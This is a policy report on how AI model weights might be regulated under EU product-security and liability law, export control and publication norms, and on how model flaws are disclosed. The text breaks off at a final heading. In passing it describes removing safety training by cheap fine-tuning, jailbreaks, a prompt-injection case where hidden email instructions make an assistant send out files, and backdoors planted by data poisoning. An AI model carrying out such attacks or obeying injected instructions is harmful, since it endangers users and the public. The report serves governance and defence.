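# Should AI model weights be regulated as security-critical products or as dual-use information?

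## What are model weights, and why does their legal category matter?

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns in training and then uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. They are stored in ordinary computer files. Anyone with the files and enough computing power can run or change the model.

Governments in the United States, the European Union and China are deciding what legal duties should attach to model weights, and they can draw on three existing approaches. Product-security law requires manufacturers to sell reasonably secure goods and repair flaws in them. Export control requires companies to get a license before sending certain technology abroad. For hazardous research, such as work on dangerous viruses, scientists, funders and journals have developed norms about what to publish and when. Weights could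 plausibly fall under any of the three. The choice matters because it determines who owes a duty, when they owe it, and what recourse there is when things go wrong.

### What is in the files

A language model is essentially a long calculation. It turns text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The weights start out close to random. The training program then repeatedly adjusts them so that the model's predictions fit the training text slightly better each time. Engineers don't choose the values of individual weights, and even specialists can explain the function of only a small part of them.

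The model card (a kind of data sheet) for *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model from Moonshot AI, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. Moonshot put them online in July 2026, and Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes. That is a little over half a byte per weight, because Moonshot stores them in a four-bit format. Over a one-gigabit connection, the whole model downloads in about three and a half hours.

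Weights are easy to confuse with source code, which programmers write and other programmers read. A model does need some code to run, so *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) reserves the term "open-weight" for models that come with a tokenizer (the part that cuts text into fragments), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. Much of that code is generic, though. Kimi K3 runs on vLLM and SGLang, public programs that also serve many other models, and it differs from those models mostly in its weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, distinguished weights from source code legally on the grounds that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights work mainly as instructions to a machine. A contributor to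 Lawfare, the legal site that also published Rozenshtein's essay, argued nearly the reverse, that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a claim to count as speech themselves.

Training data is the text and images from which the training program derives the weights. A developer can publish the weights without publishing the data. NVIDIA's page on Kimi K3 lists the size, collection and labeling of the training data as undisclosed, although The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that Moonshot released parts of its infrastructure code with the weights. For this reason, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, distinguishes open-weight models from open source ones. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and datasets, and some attach license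 terms that open source software normally lacks.

Outputs are what the model produces when someone runs it, and they can be dangerous even if nobody transfers the weights. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes a test in which the Law Reform Institute put plain questions, with no tricks to get around safeguards, to public models from four leading US developers. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data under US arms-export rules in at least one category of weaponry. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were right, so the result is a proof of concept. But it does mean that people could still obtain such information from outputs if the weights were secured. A competitor can also acquire some of a stronger model's abilities without access to its weights by training its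 own model to imitate the stronger model's outputs, a technique known as distillation.

### What a holder can do that a user cannot

Most people who use AI never have a copy of the model's weights. They have hosted access, which means that they type into an app, or their software sends requests through a programming interface (API), and the model runs on someone else's servers. The leading American labs have traditionally sold their models this way (Vagle, 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*). A model is closed-weight if its weights stay on servers the developer controls, and open-weight if anyone may download them. Kimi K3 is available both as a downloadable file and as a paid hosted service.

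A customer of the hosted service sends text and gets text back. The provider can log or filter requests, close accounts, fix the model for everyone in one step, or switch it off. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

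Nobody can do that to a downloaded file. Its holder can run the model unmonitored, for any purpose, for as long as the hardware lasts. The holder can also trivially turn off any filter the developer ships with the weights, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Safeguards trained into the model, such as refusing to help with weapons, take a little more work to remove. The holder does this by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes several experiments on this. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Yang and colleagues needed only about a hundred examples. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards, so users may weaken them by accident.

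The holder can then pass the altered model on. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) stresses that one capable person can strip out the safeguards and any number of less capable people can download the result. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* counts thousands of open-weight text models that already exist with deliberately disabled safeguards. The original developer sees none of this and usually cannot trace a given misuse to anyone.

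Users can also bypass the safeguards on hosted models. They find jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's protections through its developer's own fine-tuning service. With public weights, however, the same attack is far cheaper and the developer cannot reverse it. Someone who has the weights may still lack the hardware to run them. Notebookcheck suggests a machine such as an Nvidia DGX B200, with 1,440 gigabytes of graphics memory, plus terabytes of ordinary memory and storage, to load all of Kimi K3. That is beyond a hobbyist's own equipment, but a rented server could run the full model, and smaller open-weight models run on a laptop.

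Developers can also limit the harmful capabilities an attacker could recover from a model. Filtering harmful material out of the training data can make a model ten times as resistant to malicious fine-tuning as defenses added after training do, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though it may also weaken useful abilities. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it reported that even versions fine-tuned to do harm stayed below its thresholds for high capability. It is still uncertain how well such measures work against real attackers.

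### Three framings

This report uses "framing" to mean the legal category in which a regulator puts weights. The table describes the three candidate categories as they ordinarily apply, before anyone adapts them to AI.

| Framing | Thing regulated | Who carries the duty | Act that triggers it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product security (for example the EU's Cyber Resilience Act) | Hardware and software products | The manufacturer, with lighter duties for importers and distributors | Placing the product on the market | Security updates, withdrawal or recall, fines |
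| Export control of dual-use technology (civilian technology with military or other harmful uses) | Listed goods, software and technology | The exporter | Sending the item abroad, or releasing it to a foreign person at home | Refusal of a license; civil and criminal penalties |
| Publication norms for hazardous research | Findings and methods that could help someone do harm | Researchers, their institutions, funders and journals | The decision to publish | Leaving out details, delay, access for vetted readers only |

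Uploading a model for anyone to download has different consequences under each of the table's three rows. If the weights are a product, the manufacturer's duties may begin with the upload. If they are information, the upload may end the government's control over them, because US export rules exclude "published" information, which roughly means information that is open to the public with no restriction on passing it further. Under publication norms, the company should have justified the upload beforehand, to colleagues more than to any court.

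Each of the three categories is a reasonable choice, because weights share features with everything in the table. They resemble a product in that they can be run to perform tasks. Moonshot advertises that Kimi K3 can work through long software projects with minimal human oversight. Other companies build the model into their own goods and inherit its flaws, much as a carmaker inherits a faulty brake part. Like many software licenses, the one on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* download page says the model is supplied "as is", without any warranty, and that the company accepts no liability for damage.

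Weights also behave like information because they are files. Copying them costs almost nothing, and the copy is identical to the original, which stays in place. People can download and redistribute published weights "freely and indefinitely" (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026). By contrast, a faulty brake part has to go through a factory and a port before it can hurt anyone in another country, and inspectors can check it at either.

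Weights are also a strategic asset. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and a thief would save nearly all of that. US states have started to legislate for this. An Illinois law that takes effect on January 1, 2027 requires large developers to protect their weights against theft, tampering and unauthorized access. Nee, in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, counts weights among the most valuable things those companies own. This third comparison fits poorly with the other two, because products and information are valuable when they reach customers and readers, while much of a strategic asset's value comes from other people not having it.

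### Release and theft

Weights leave a developer's control in two main ways, and a framing that handles one well may handle the other badly.

The developer of an open-weight model gives up control by choice. Its name is on the model, and before uploading the weights it can test them, delay or cancel the release, or stage it by giving access to a small group first and to more people later. It can also attach conditions. Moonshot lets anyone run, copy, alter and sell Kimi K3, but a company that sells access to the model as a service must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot once its revenue passes $20 million over twelve months. Such terms constrain businesses that worry about being sued. After the upload, the developer has little control beyond these terms. Hosting platforms can delete a model, which deters casual users, but they cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded.

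When model weights are stolen, the developer loses control of them against its will, with no announcement or license, and may not know for some time that a copy exists. The thief could be an amateur hacker, an insider or an intelligence service, and has none of a company's reputational, legal or commercial reasons to be careful. The stolen model is also likely to be more capable than an openly released one, since closed models are on average more capable, though the gap has been shrinking. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities (cited in Hedlin 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). On that measure, a thief gains a lead of some months over what anybody can download for free, and more if the company has not yet put the stolen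 model on sale.

Release and theft also spread copies differently. A release makes the weights available to everyone at once, together with the code to run them. A thief may prefer to keep the only stolen copy, and one who took only the weights would still have to find or rebuild the software needed to run them.

Developers regularly release model weights. As of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of weights being stolen, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Thefts may have gone unreported, because neither a careful thief nor an embarrassed victim has much reason to publicize one. Some developers have promised to secure their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public promises. AI data centers may be unable to withstand the best-equipped attackers.

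### Five criteria for a framing

Five questions serve to compare the framings on both events.

1. Is there an identifiable party to carry the duty? A regulator can write to a company with an office and a bank account. It is much less clear who should answer for an open-weight model that a stranger has altered and uploaded again under another name.

2. Does the law act at a moment when control still exists? For weights that moment comes before the upload or before the break-in. A duty that starts later falls on someone who can no longer do much about it.

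3. Does the remedy work once copies have spread? The provider of a hosted model can repair it for all users together. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version but cannot make anyone install it, and someone who wants the old flaw will keep the old file. A remedy that only slows people down may still be worth having.

4. Does it reach foreign and anonymous actors? Most of the capable open-weight models now come from China, Hedlin notes, while those who download them can be anywhere. Even users of hosted services can hide who and where they are, as Just Security observes of the export rules, which often turn on exactly those facts.

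5. What does it cost legitimate users? Researchers use open weights to study how models work and to test them for flaws. Small companies adapt them to minority languages, legal drafting or medical notes, and anyone with sensitive records can process them without sending them to a third party. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, though it wanted the government to be able to watch for danger and to act. The models of that year were much weaker than today's. A common way to weigh the cost is to ask about marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. The method has a known weakness, which is that a long series of releases, each adding only a little, can add up to a great deal.

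## Are model weights a product under product-security law?

Model weights are sometimes a product under product-security law. European Union law clearly covers weights that a company ships inside an application it sells, and it mostly leaves out weights that stay on a developer's servers. Whether it covers weights that anyone can download depends on wording in the *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), Regulation 2024/2847, that lawmakers wrote with other things in mind. The Act sets security requirements for most hardware and software that connects to a device or network. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, mention smart door locks, baby monitors and connected toys, but none of its 51 definitions mentions model weights.

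The European Commission has published frequently asked questions about the law, first issued in December 2025, and formal guidance, which it circulated as a draft in March 2026 and adopted on July 27. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

Vulnerabilities were widespread in connected products, security updates were too few and inconsistent, and buyers lacked the information and understanding to choose secure products or use them securely. Lawmakers responded by extending to software a method the EU already used for goods such as machinery and radio equipment. The manufacturer checks its product against the law's requirements, declares that the product conforms, and attaches the CE mark. Some riskier categories need a stricter procedure. National authorities police the market. Fines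 can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm CMS.

The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) list three conditions that an item must meet to fall under the law. First, it must be a "product with digital elements", which means software or hardware, including components sold separately. Software means "the part of an electronic information system which consists of computer code". Second, someone must supply it on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the customer pays. Third, its intended or foreseeable use must include a data connection, which can be indirect, through a larger system. A product also includes its "remote data processing", which is any processing on a distant server that the manufacturer designed or is responsible for, and that the product needs to perform one of its functions.

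Most duties fall on the manufacturer, which is whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name or trademark. Importers and distributors have lighter duties. Anyone who substantially modifies another company's product and supplies the result can also become a manufacturer. A modification is substantial if it affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or changes its intended purpose.

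Open-source software faces lighter rules because much of it comes from volunteers and foundations that sell nothing. An "open-source software steward" is an organization that gives sustained support to free software meant for commercial use but does not place it on the market. Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* requires a steward to keep a documented cybersecurity policy. A steward may not attach the CE mark. Its reporting duties depend on how much it does. Under the March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), a steward whose engineers work on the software must report exploited flaws, but a foundation that only manages branding and events need not.

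Security by design means that the manufacturer assesses the product's risks and builds it accordingly before selling it. Annex I lists the requirements in two parts, one for the product and one for how the manufacturer handles vulnerabilities (weaknesses that an attacker can exploit). Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that a manufacturer may depart from a requirement that is incompatible with the nature of its product, if it documents the problem and reduces the risk some other way. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) is therefore slightly too strong in calling them hard minimum requirements. AI developers may well want to use that exception, but a manufacturer can't simply decide how much risk it is comfortable with. If the available measures leave too much risk, it may have to change the product's design, functions or purpose.

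A manufacturer places software on the market when it first offers the finished version for distribution or use in the EU. The draft guidance treats the manufacturer as having supplied "a virtually infinite number of copies" at that moment, so a copy of the same version downloaded two weeks later counts as placed on the market on the original date. If this rule applied to weights, the manufacturer would have to meet its duties before uploading them, while it still has control.

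After the sale, the manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities for a support period, which can be shorter than five years only if people will probably stop using the product sooner. Security updates during this period are free. Each update must stay available for at least ten years, or for the rest of the support period if that is longer, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 2*. A manufacturer that has since released a substantially modified version may fix only the newest version, provided, among other things, that users of older versions can get it free. That would suit AI companies, which replace their models often. An AI company might also argue that nobody will use a given model for five years, though downloaded copies can be used indefinitely. Whether an update can repair a flawed model is a separate, technical question.

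Most of these duties start on December 11, 2027. The duty to report certain attacks started on September 11, 2026, and also covers products already on the market (Jones Day, 2026). Until December 2027, a company whose model counts as a product must report these attacks on it but has no duty under this law to design it securely.

### The reporting clock

Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines apply to severe incidents that affect a product's security, with a final report due within a month, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* reporting page. Manufacturers report through a single online platform to the national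 computer-security response team where they have their main establishment, and normally to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at the same time.

The reporting period starts when the manufacturer becomes aware, which the Commission interprets as being reasonably certain after an initial assessment. According to an unofficial guide, cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), the platform opened without a working field for the time of awareness in reports of exploited vulnerabilities. Companies therefore need their own records of what they knew and when. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says the reporting duty continues after the support period ends, so a developer that has stopped maintaining a model may still have to report attacks on it.

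The definition of an actively exploited vulnerability fits some attacks on models much better than others. It requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw in a system without the owner's permission. If an attacker hides instructions in an email, and a company's AI assistant reads the email and sends out confidential files, the attacker has exploited someone else's system. The manufacturer probably has to report this if the assistant is legally a product and the trick worked because of a flaw in it. If someone instead downloads an open-weight model onto their own computer, trains away its refusals and asks it to write malware, they are altering a system they own. Nobody has exploited it without the owner's permission, so the definition as worded does not trigger the duty to report.

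The main limitation of the Cyber Resilience Act as a way of governing weights is that it protects a product's users from attackers but does much less to protect everyone else from those users. The security incidents it covers are those that harm a product's ability to protect data or functions. Its definitions do include "reasonably foreseeable misuse", so a manufacturer can't plan only for customers who use the product as intended. But a model that explains how to grow a dangerous pathogen can still be secure in the Act's sense.

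### Weights inside a paid application

If a company builds an open-weight model into its accounting software and sells the result under its own name, the software is a product with digital elements, the company is the manufacturer, and the weights are part of the product. CMS reaches the same conclusion and sees little legal difference between building in a downloaded model and calling a commercial one through an API.

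Companies have started to prepare on this basis. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act*, describe a trial with SEUXDR, a security-monitoring product that uses a language model to help respond to attacks. They classified the product and registered its parts, then gathered evidence, matched it to the Act's requirements, listed the gaps and assembled a file for auditors. They needed AI-specific controls as well as the usual security controls. Throughout, they treated the monitoring product as what the Act regulates, and the language model as a source of risk within it.

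The manufacturer must exercise due diligence over components that it did not make. If it uses a model without checking the file, its product may contain malicious code. CMS cites security researchers who found about 100 models on one large public repository that ran malicious code when loaded. The repository's scanning partner reported some 350,000 unsafe or suspicious findings across all the models it examined, and attackers can evade such scans by compressing a file in an unusual format.

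If the manufacturer finds a flaw in the model, it must deal with the flaw in its own product and report it to the model's maintainer, if the model still has one. It has to notify the authorities only if an attacker has exploited the flaw in the manufacturer's own product.

A model that the application reaches through another company's API falls outside the definition of remote data processing, because the application's maker did not design that service and is not responsible for it. The maker must still account for the risks of using the model, including the risk that its provider suddenly changes it. The provider may have no obligations under the Cyber Resilience Act.

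CMS also regards fine-tuning as a strong indicator of substantial modification. This seems right when fine-tuning gives a model a new purpose or weakens its protection against attackers, but doubtful for a small adjustment of tone, which may do neither. The classification matters because whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties. Those duties cover only the modified part if the change does not affect the security of the rest of the product.

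### Hosted access alone

A model that people use only through a website is outside the scope of the Cyber Resilience Act. The March draft of the guidance made this unclear by describing software as something a company might offer for "download or remote access", although the FAQs already excluded most standalone cloud services. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the final guidance covers only software that the user obtains and runs on their own systems. This includes phone apps but not web applications used only in a browser, unless they support the functions of another product.

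That exception is important for AI companies because most of them also offer an app. The recitals to the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* give the example of a mobile app that needs an API service from the same manufacturer, and treat both the app and the service as in scope. A chatbot app can do almost nothing without its model, so the model on the company's servers is probably part of the product, even though the user never receives the weights. A company that offered the same model only through a browser would have no such product.

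Even then, the duties cover only the processing that the app needs. The recitals expressly rule out a duty to manage the risks to the manufacturer's networks as a whole, though a thief might well reach the weights through those networks. Medium-sized and larger cloud providers have security duties under a separate law, Directive 2022/2555.

### A bare weights file

Suppose a university group uploads a file of weights to a public repository without an application. To be a product, the file must be either hardware or software, and software means computer code. Under the draft guidance, computer code can be machine code, which a processor executes directly, or source code, which people write in a programming language and a computer compiles or interprets. Weights are neither. The processor executes a program that reads the weights and does arithmetic with them, much as a spreadsheet program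 does with a column of figures. Recital 17 also refers to "software and data" that people share openly, which suggests that lawmakers considered data distinct from software.

There is a reasonable argument that the definition does cover weights. A law firm's article on Mondaq takes it to include any code that lets someone give orders to a computer, and weights have far more influence on what a model does than the generic program that loads them. Rozenshtein's argument that weights work mainly as instructions to a machine supports the same reading, although he was writing about the US Constitution. It would also be odd if a manufacturer could exempt most of its product's behavior from security law by moving it from code into numbers.

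Open-weight models normally come with some code, and the malicious models on the public repository show that a model file can itself contain executable code. Most releases therefore include software, whether or not the weights count as software. A court might treat the whole release as one product, or it might treat the code as the product and the weights as accompanying data. The Commission's explanation of computer code does not settle this.

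The requirement of a data connection is a lesser obstacle. A model file can't connect to anything by itself, but an indirect connection is enough, and people routinely run models on networked servers.

None of this is likely to matter for the university, which neither charges for the model nor earns anything from it. The draft guidance treats people who share free and open-source code on public repositories as not placing it on the market. The university might be a steward if it kept supporting a model meant for commercial use, but it would probably have no obligations if it uploaded the file and moved on to other research.

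### Free weights from a company that sells hosting

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is an example of the hardest of the four cases, which is also common in the industry. If the weights count as software, Moonshot's duties depend on whether the model is free and open-source software and whether Moonshot makes money from it in the relevant sense.

Free and open-source software must have a license that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it freely, and its source code must be public. Kimi K3's license probably doesn't qualify, because companies above a certain revenue need a separate agreement with Moonshot to sell access to the model. For a model under a fully permissive license, it is unclear what counts as source code. It could be the training code and data, which most developers withhold, or the weights, which people alter when they adapt a model. The draft guidance requires public source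 code because without it people can't practically modify or reuse a program. People routinely modify and reuse open-weight models without the training data, so the rule's purpose supports accepting public weights as enough, although its wording makes that awkward.

Software does not qualify as open source if the developer shares the source code only with a limited group or on conditions. A model released first to vetted researchers, as a precaution, would therefore not qualify during that stage. If that release were also commercial, the cautious company could face heavier duties than one that published everything on the first day.

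A model that is not open source falls under the ordinary test of commercial activity, which can include supplying goods for free. The Commission looks at how regularly the supplier provides its goods, what the goods are like and what the supplier intends. A company that regularly publishes its best models and sells access to them would have trouble showing that its activity is non-commercial. It would probably count as a manufacturer and have the full set of duties from December 2027.

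The result could be quite different for a model that does qualify as open source, because the test is then whether the publisher monetizes the software. In the Commission's draft examples, a free VPN app (a tool for private internet connections) counts as commercial if users can pay through it for extra servers, but a free command-line tool does not, even if its author sells optional training in how to use it. Under the draft, when a company offers a free "community" version and a paid version of nearly the same program, the free one is not on the market and the company is only its steward. Orrick's account of the final guidance includes the same rule on community versions.

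Releasing free weights while selling hosting looks more like the community version than the VPN. Downloaded weights do not lead the user to the developer's paid service, and the user can run them on a rented machine without dealing with the developer again. The best argument against this is that the recitals list "an intention to monetise" as a sign of commercial activity, and free weights are good advertising for a hosting business. The steward reading still seems better for a permissively licensed model, but the guidance does not settle the question. The Commission has left open the possibility of later guidance on how the Cyber Resilience Act fits with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, which has its own exemption for open-source models.

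A manufacturer must assess risks, provide free updates for years and affix the CE mark, while a steward needs a cybersecurity policy and has some reporting duties. A single restrictive clause in a license could move a developer from the lighter regime to the heavier one. Not-for-profit developers are safer, because the draft guidance exempts even a browser that earns money from search engines if its publisher spends all the profits on not-for-profit aims.

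### Liability for software and for information

A separate EU law, the revised Product Liability Directive, covers compensation for harm. It dates from the same day in October 2024 as the Cyber Resilience Act, and member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Article 5, as given in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, entitles any natural person who suffers damage from a defective product to compensation. Liability is no-fault, so the injured person need not prove that the manufacturer was careless.

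Recital 13 of the Directive, which Lexaris reproduces, treats software as a product whether it is stored on a device or reached through the cloud. A chart by IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, lists AI systems among the products covered. But Recital 13 excludes information, including the content of media files and e-books and "the mere source code of software".

So the two laws classify some of the same things differently. A hosted model in a browser is generally not a product under the Cyber Resilience Act, but it is one under the Directive. Source code is treated the opposite way. In an example from the Commission's draft guidance, a company that licenses source code to a customer as a text file has placed a product on the market for security purposes, but a footnote adds that the same code is not a product for liability purposes. A developer of weights therefore can't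 infer its position under one law from its position under the other.

Of the Directive's two categories, software and information, software is the closer fit for model weights, particularly when the developer supplies them with the code needed to run them. The recital includes software because it can cause damage "through its execution", and the damage a model does comes from running it. A developer could still argue that it has only published information, and that liability begins with whoever builds a working system from it. Like an e-book, a weights file does nothing until another program opens it, and like source code, it needs further processing before it can have any effect. The e-book comparison is limited, because people get the content of an e-book by reading it and nobody uses weights that way. But the Directive also excludes source code, which leaves the developer's argument open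 for weights published without the code to run them.

Many injured people will never need to settle whether model weights are a product, because they can sue the company whose application or hosted service harmed them. The question matters when that company is insolvent or hard to find and the victim turns to the developer of the underlying model. The Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reads it as applying fully to open-weight models that form part of a commercial offering, and as treating anyone who substantially modifies a product as a manufacturer. If an anonymous user removes a model's safeguards and uploads the result, the legally responsible party may therefore be someone nobody can find. The original developer could argue that its own version was not defective.

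### The United States

US law has no equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act, since no federal statute sets security requirements for software in general. Congress has legislated for particular cases, such as connected medical devices and the connected devices that federal agencies buy, and California requires reasonable security features in connected devices sold there. These laws apply to devices, and a weights file is not a device. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including false promises about security, but it does so case by case and usually after something has gone wrong. It has no general power to require every company that sells software to provide five years of updates or to report within 24 hours.

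Claims for injury mostly fall under state law, where judges have also had to distinguish products from information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia when picking and eating mushrooms and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also be a product. A language model that gives the same bad advice is software, but the user reads its answer much as they would read the book.

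American software companies also rely heavily on contracts that disclaim warranties, much like the "as is" clause in Kimi K3's license. Illinois's new law covers protecting weights from theft, but not protecting customers from flaws in a model they have bought or downloaded.

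## Can a flaw in model weights be disclosed and patched?

Some flaws in model weights can be disclosed and patched. If a flaw endangers the people who hold the weights, as a hidden backdoor does, the developer can announce it and publish a corrected version, and most holders will want to switch. But if the flaw is that the model will help its holder harm other people, holders who want to do so have no reason to switch, and they may learn from the announcement which old version to keep. The duty to repair in product-security law therefore works much better for flaws that endanger holders than for flaws that help holders harm others.

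### How companies handle ordinary software flaws

Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually tells the maker privately and allows it some time to fix the flaw before publishing anything, a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The flaw also gets a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, a public catalogue that the non-profit MITRE maintains with backing from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. A hospital's IT department and a software vendor can use the number to confirm that they are talking about the same flaw.

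OpenAI (2025) has a fairly typical policy. It aims to acknowledge a report within three business days, and its security team then checks the flaw and judges its severity. After confirming the flaw, the team often reserves a CVE number, which stays private while engineers work on a fix. OpenAI treats the report as confidential, asks the reporter to do the same, and agrees on a timetable for publication once the fix is ready. It generally assigns numbers only to flaws in software it distributes, not to flaws on its own servers. That makes sense because CVE numbers are mostly used to tell people who have a copy of the software to update it, and nobody outside the company has a copy of what runs on its servers.

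AI has strained this system by finding so many flaws in ordinary software. Participants at a CVE Program forum in July described rising workloads at every stage, from checking reports to fixing the flaws (CVE Program, 2026). *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's five-stage plan for handling flaws found by AI lets the software's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

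### Which model flaws count as vulnerabilities?

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* takes a narrow view of when a model should get a CVE number. CVE policy defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability, which roughly means that it lets an outsider read secrets, tamper with something or stop the system from working. NVIDIA would also ask whether the model has failed at its intended job in a way that breaks one of those guarantees, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that a CVE number would help its users fix it. The company thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no, and would give the number to the surrounding software instead.

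Bugs in the code that loads a model, such as those that let a model file run malicious code, can clearly be disclosed and patched. The weakness lies in the file format and the software that reads it. The software's maker can issue an ordinary patch, and converting the file to a safer format removes the danger without changing the weights.

A backdoor is harder to assign to the surrounding software. It is a hidden behavior that an attacker can plant by adding poisoned examples to the training data (data poisoning), so that an image classifier, for example, mislabels any picture with a certain mark on it. The flaw is in the weights themselves, and only in particular files. NVIDIA accepts that a CVE number may be useful here, although it often prefers to check where the data and files came from. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies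 and bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws), collected 140 AI-specific vulnerabilities from those policies. Vendors that listed data poisoning treated it as eligible for a report more than 80% of the time.

Jailbreaks cause the most disagreement. OpenAI excludes them from its CVE policy and directs people who find them to separate safety channels. NVIDIA compares a jailbreak to an attack on a database through a carelessly built website. The database answers queries as designed, and the website is at fault for passing on the attacker's query. On this view, whoever builds an application around a model should detect and limit hostile inputs. Transluce, a non-profit AI evaluator, treats the most serious cases as security vulnerabilities in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in August 2026. These are universal jailbreaks, which work on a broad range of requests, and weaknesses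 that give an attacker real help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

The database comparison is not very convincing. Nobody expects a database to refuse queries on moral grounds, but developers deliberately train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a jailbreak defeats something the developer built. And an attacker who has downloaded the weights can use the model directly, without an application whose maker could fix anything. NVIDIA's second question is harder to dismiss. Many jailbreaks work on several models, and users might learn little more from a CVE number for one model than that people can jailbreak language models.

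Transluce also counts a flaw as a security vulnerability only if a specific technical fix exists and is feasible. The same jailbreak could therefore count as a vulnerability in a hosted model but not in a downloadable one, because the developer can fix the hosted model but nobody can fix the downloaded copies.

A harmful capability fits the CVE definition even less well, because it is not a malfunction. A model that can write a working attack on the Linux operating system may be doing what its developer trained it to do, and a security team can use the same skill to find flaws in its own software. Yet harmful capabilities are the main reason people worry about open weights, and jailbreaks matter largely because they give access to these capabilities.

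### Reporting systems for AI flaws

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this dispute by collecting all kinds of reports. Following work that Longpre co-wrote in 2025, it defines a flaw as any conditions or behaviors that allow someone to violate a policy, even an unwritten one, on safety, security or other undesirable effects. It defines "vulnerability" and "hazard" identically, as conditions that may lead to an incident, and notes that security professionals use the first term and safety engineers the second. The argument about jailbreaks is therefore partly between these two professions.

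Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Many people who study AI flaws did not know that developers had reporting channels. One form had 7 fields and another had 53, and only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. The researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect a competitor's model. They conclude that AI flaw reporting is decades behind software flaw reporting.

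Their alternative is a single form with six required fields. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. Reporters must also say whether the flaw involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to possess, and those who answer yes are directed to the proper authorities. The reporter can then send the same report to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes a similar system in which coordination centers label each report and organizations subscribe to the labels that concern them. Meta, for instance, would receive every report labeled with its model Llama 3.3.

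Developers also need to decide which reports to deal with first. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks modeled on the one security teams use for software flaws. It grades a jailbreak by how much capability it gives the attacker, how broadly it works and how easy it is to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). Outsiders could use such a scale too. In 2026 a jailbreak report on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 became an export-control matter when there was no agreed measure of how bad the jailbreak was.

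These proposals get information to developers faster. The developer of an open-weight model must then reach everyone who has a copy, but no one has a list of those people or of the altered versions that others have uploaded. Longpre and colleagues leave for future work the flaws that spread through fine-tuning.

### Repairing hosted and downloaded models

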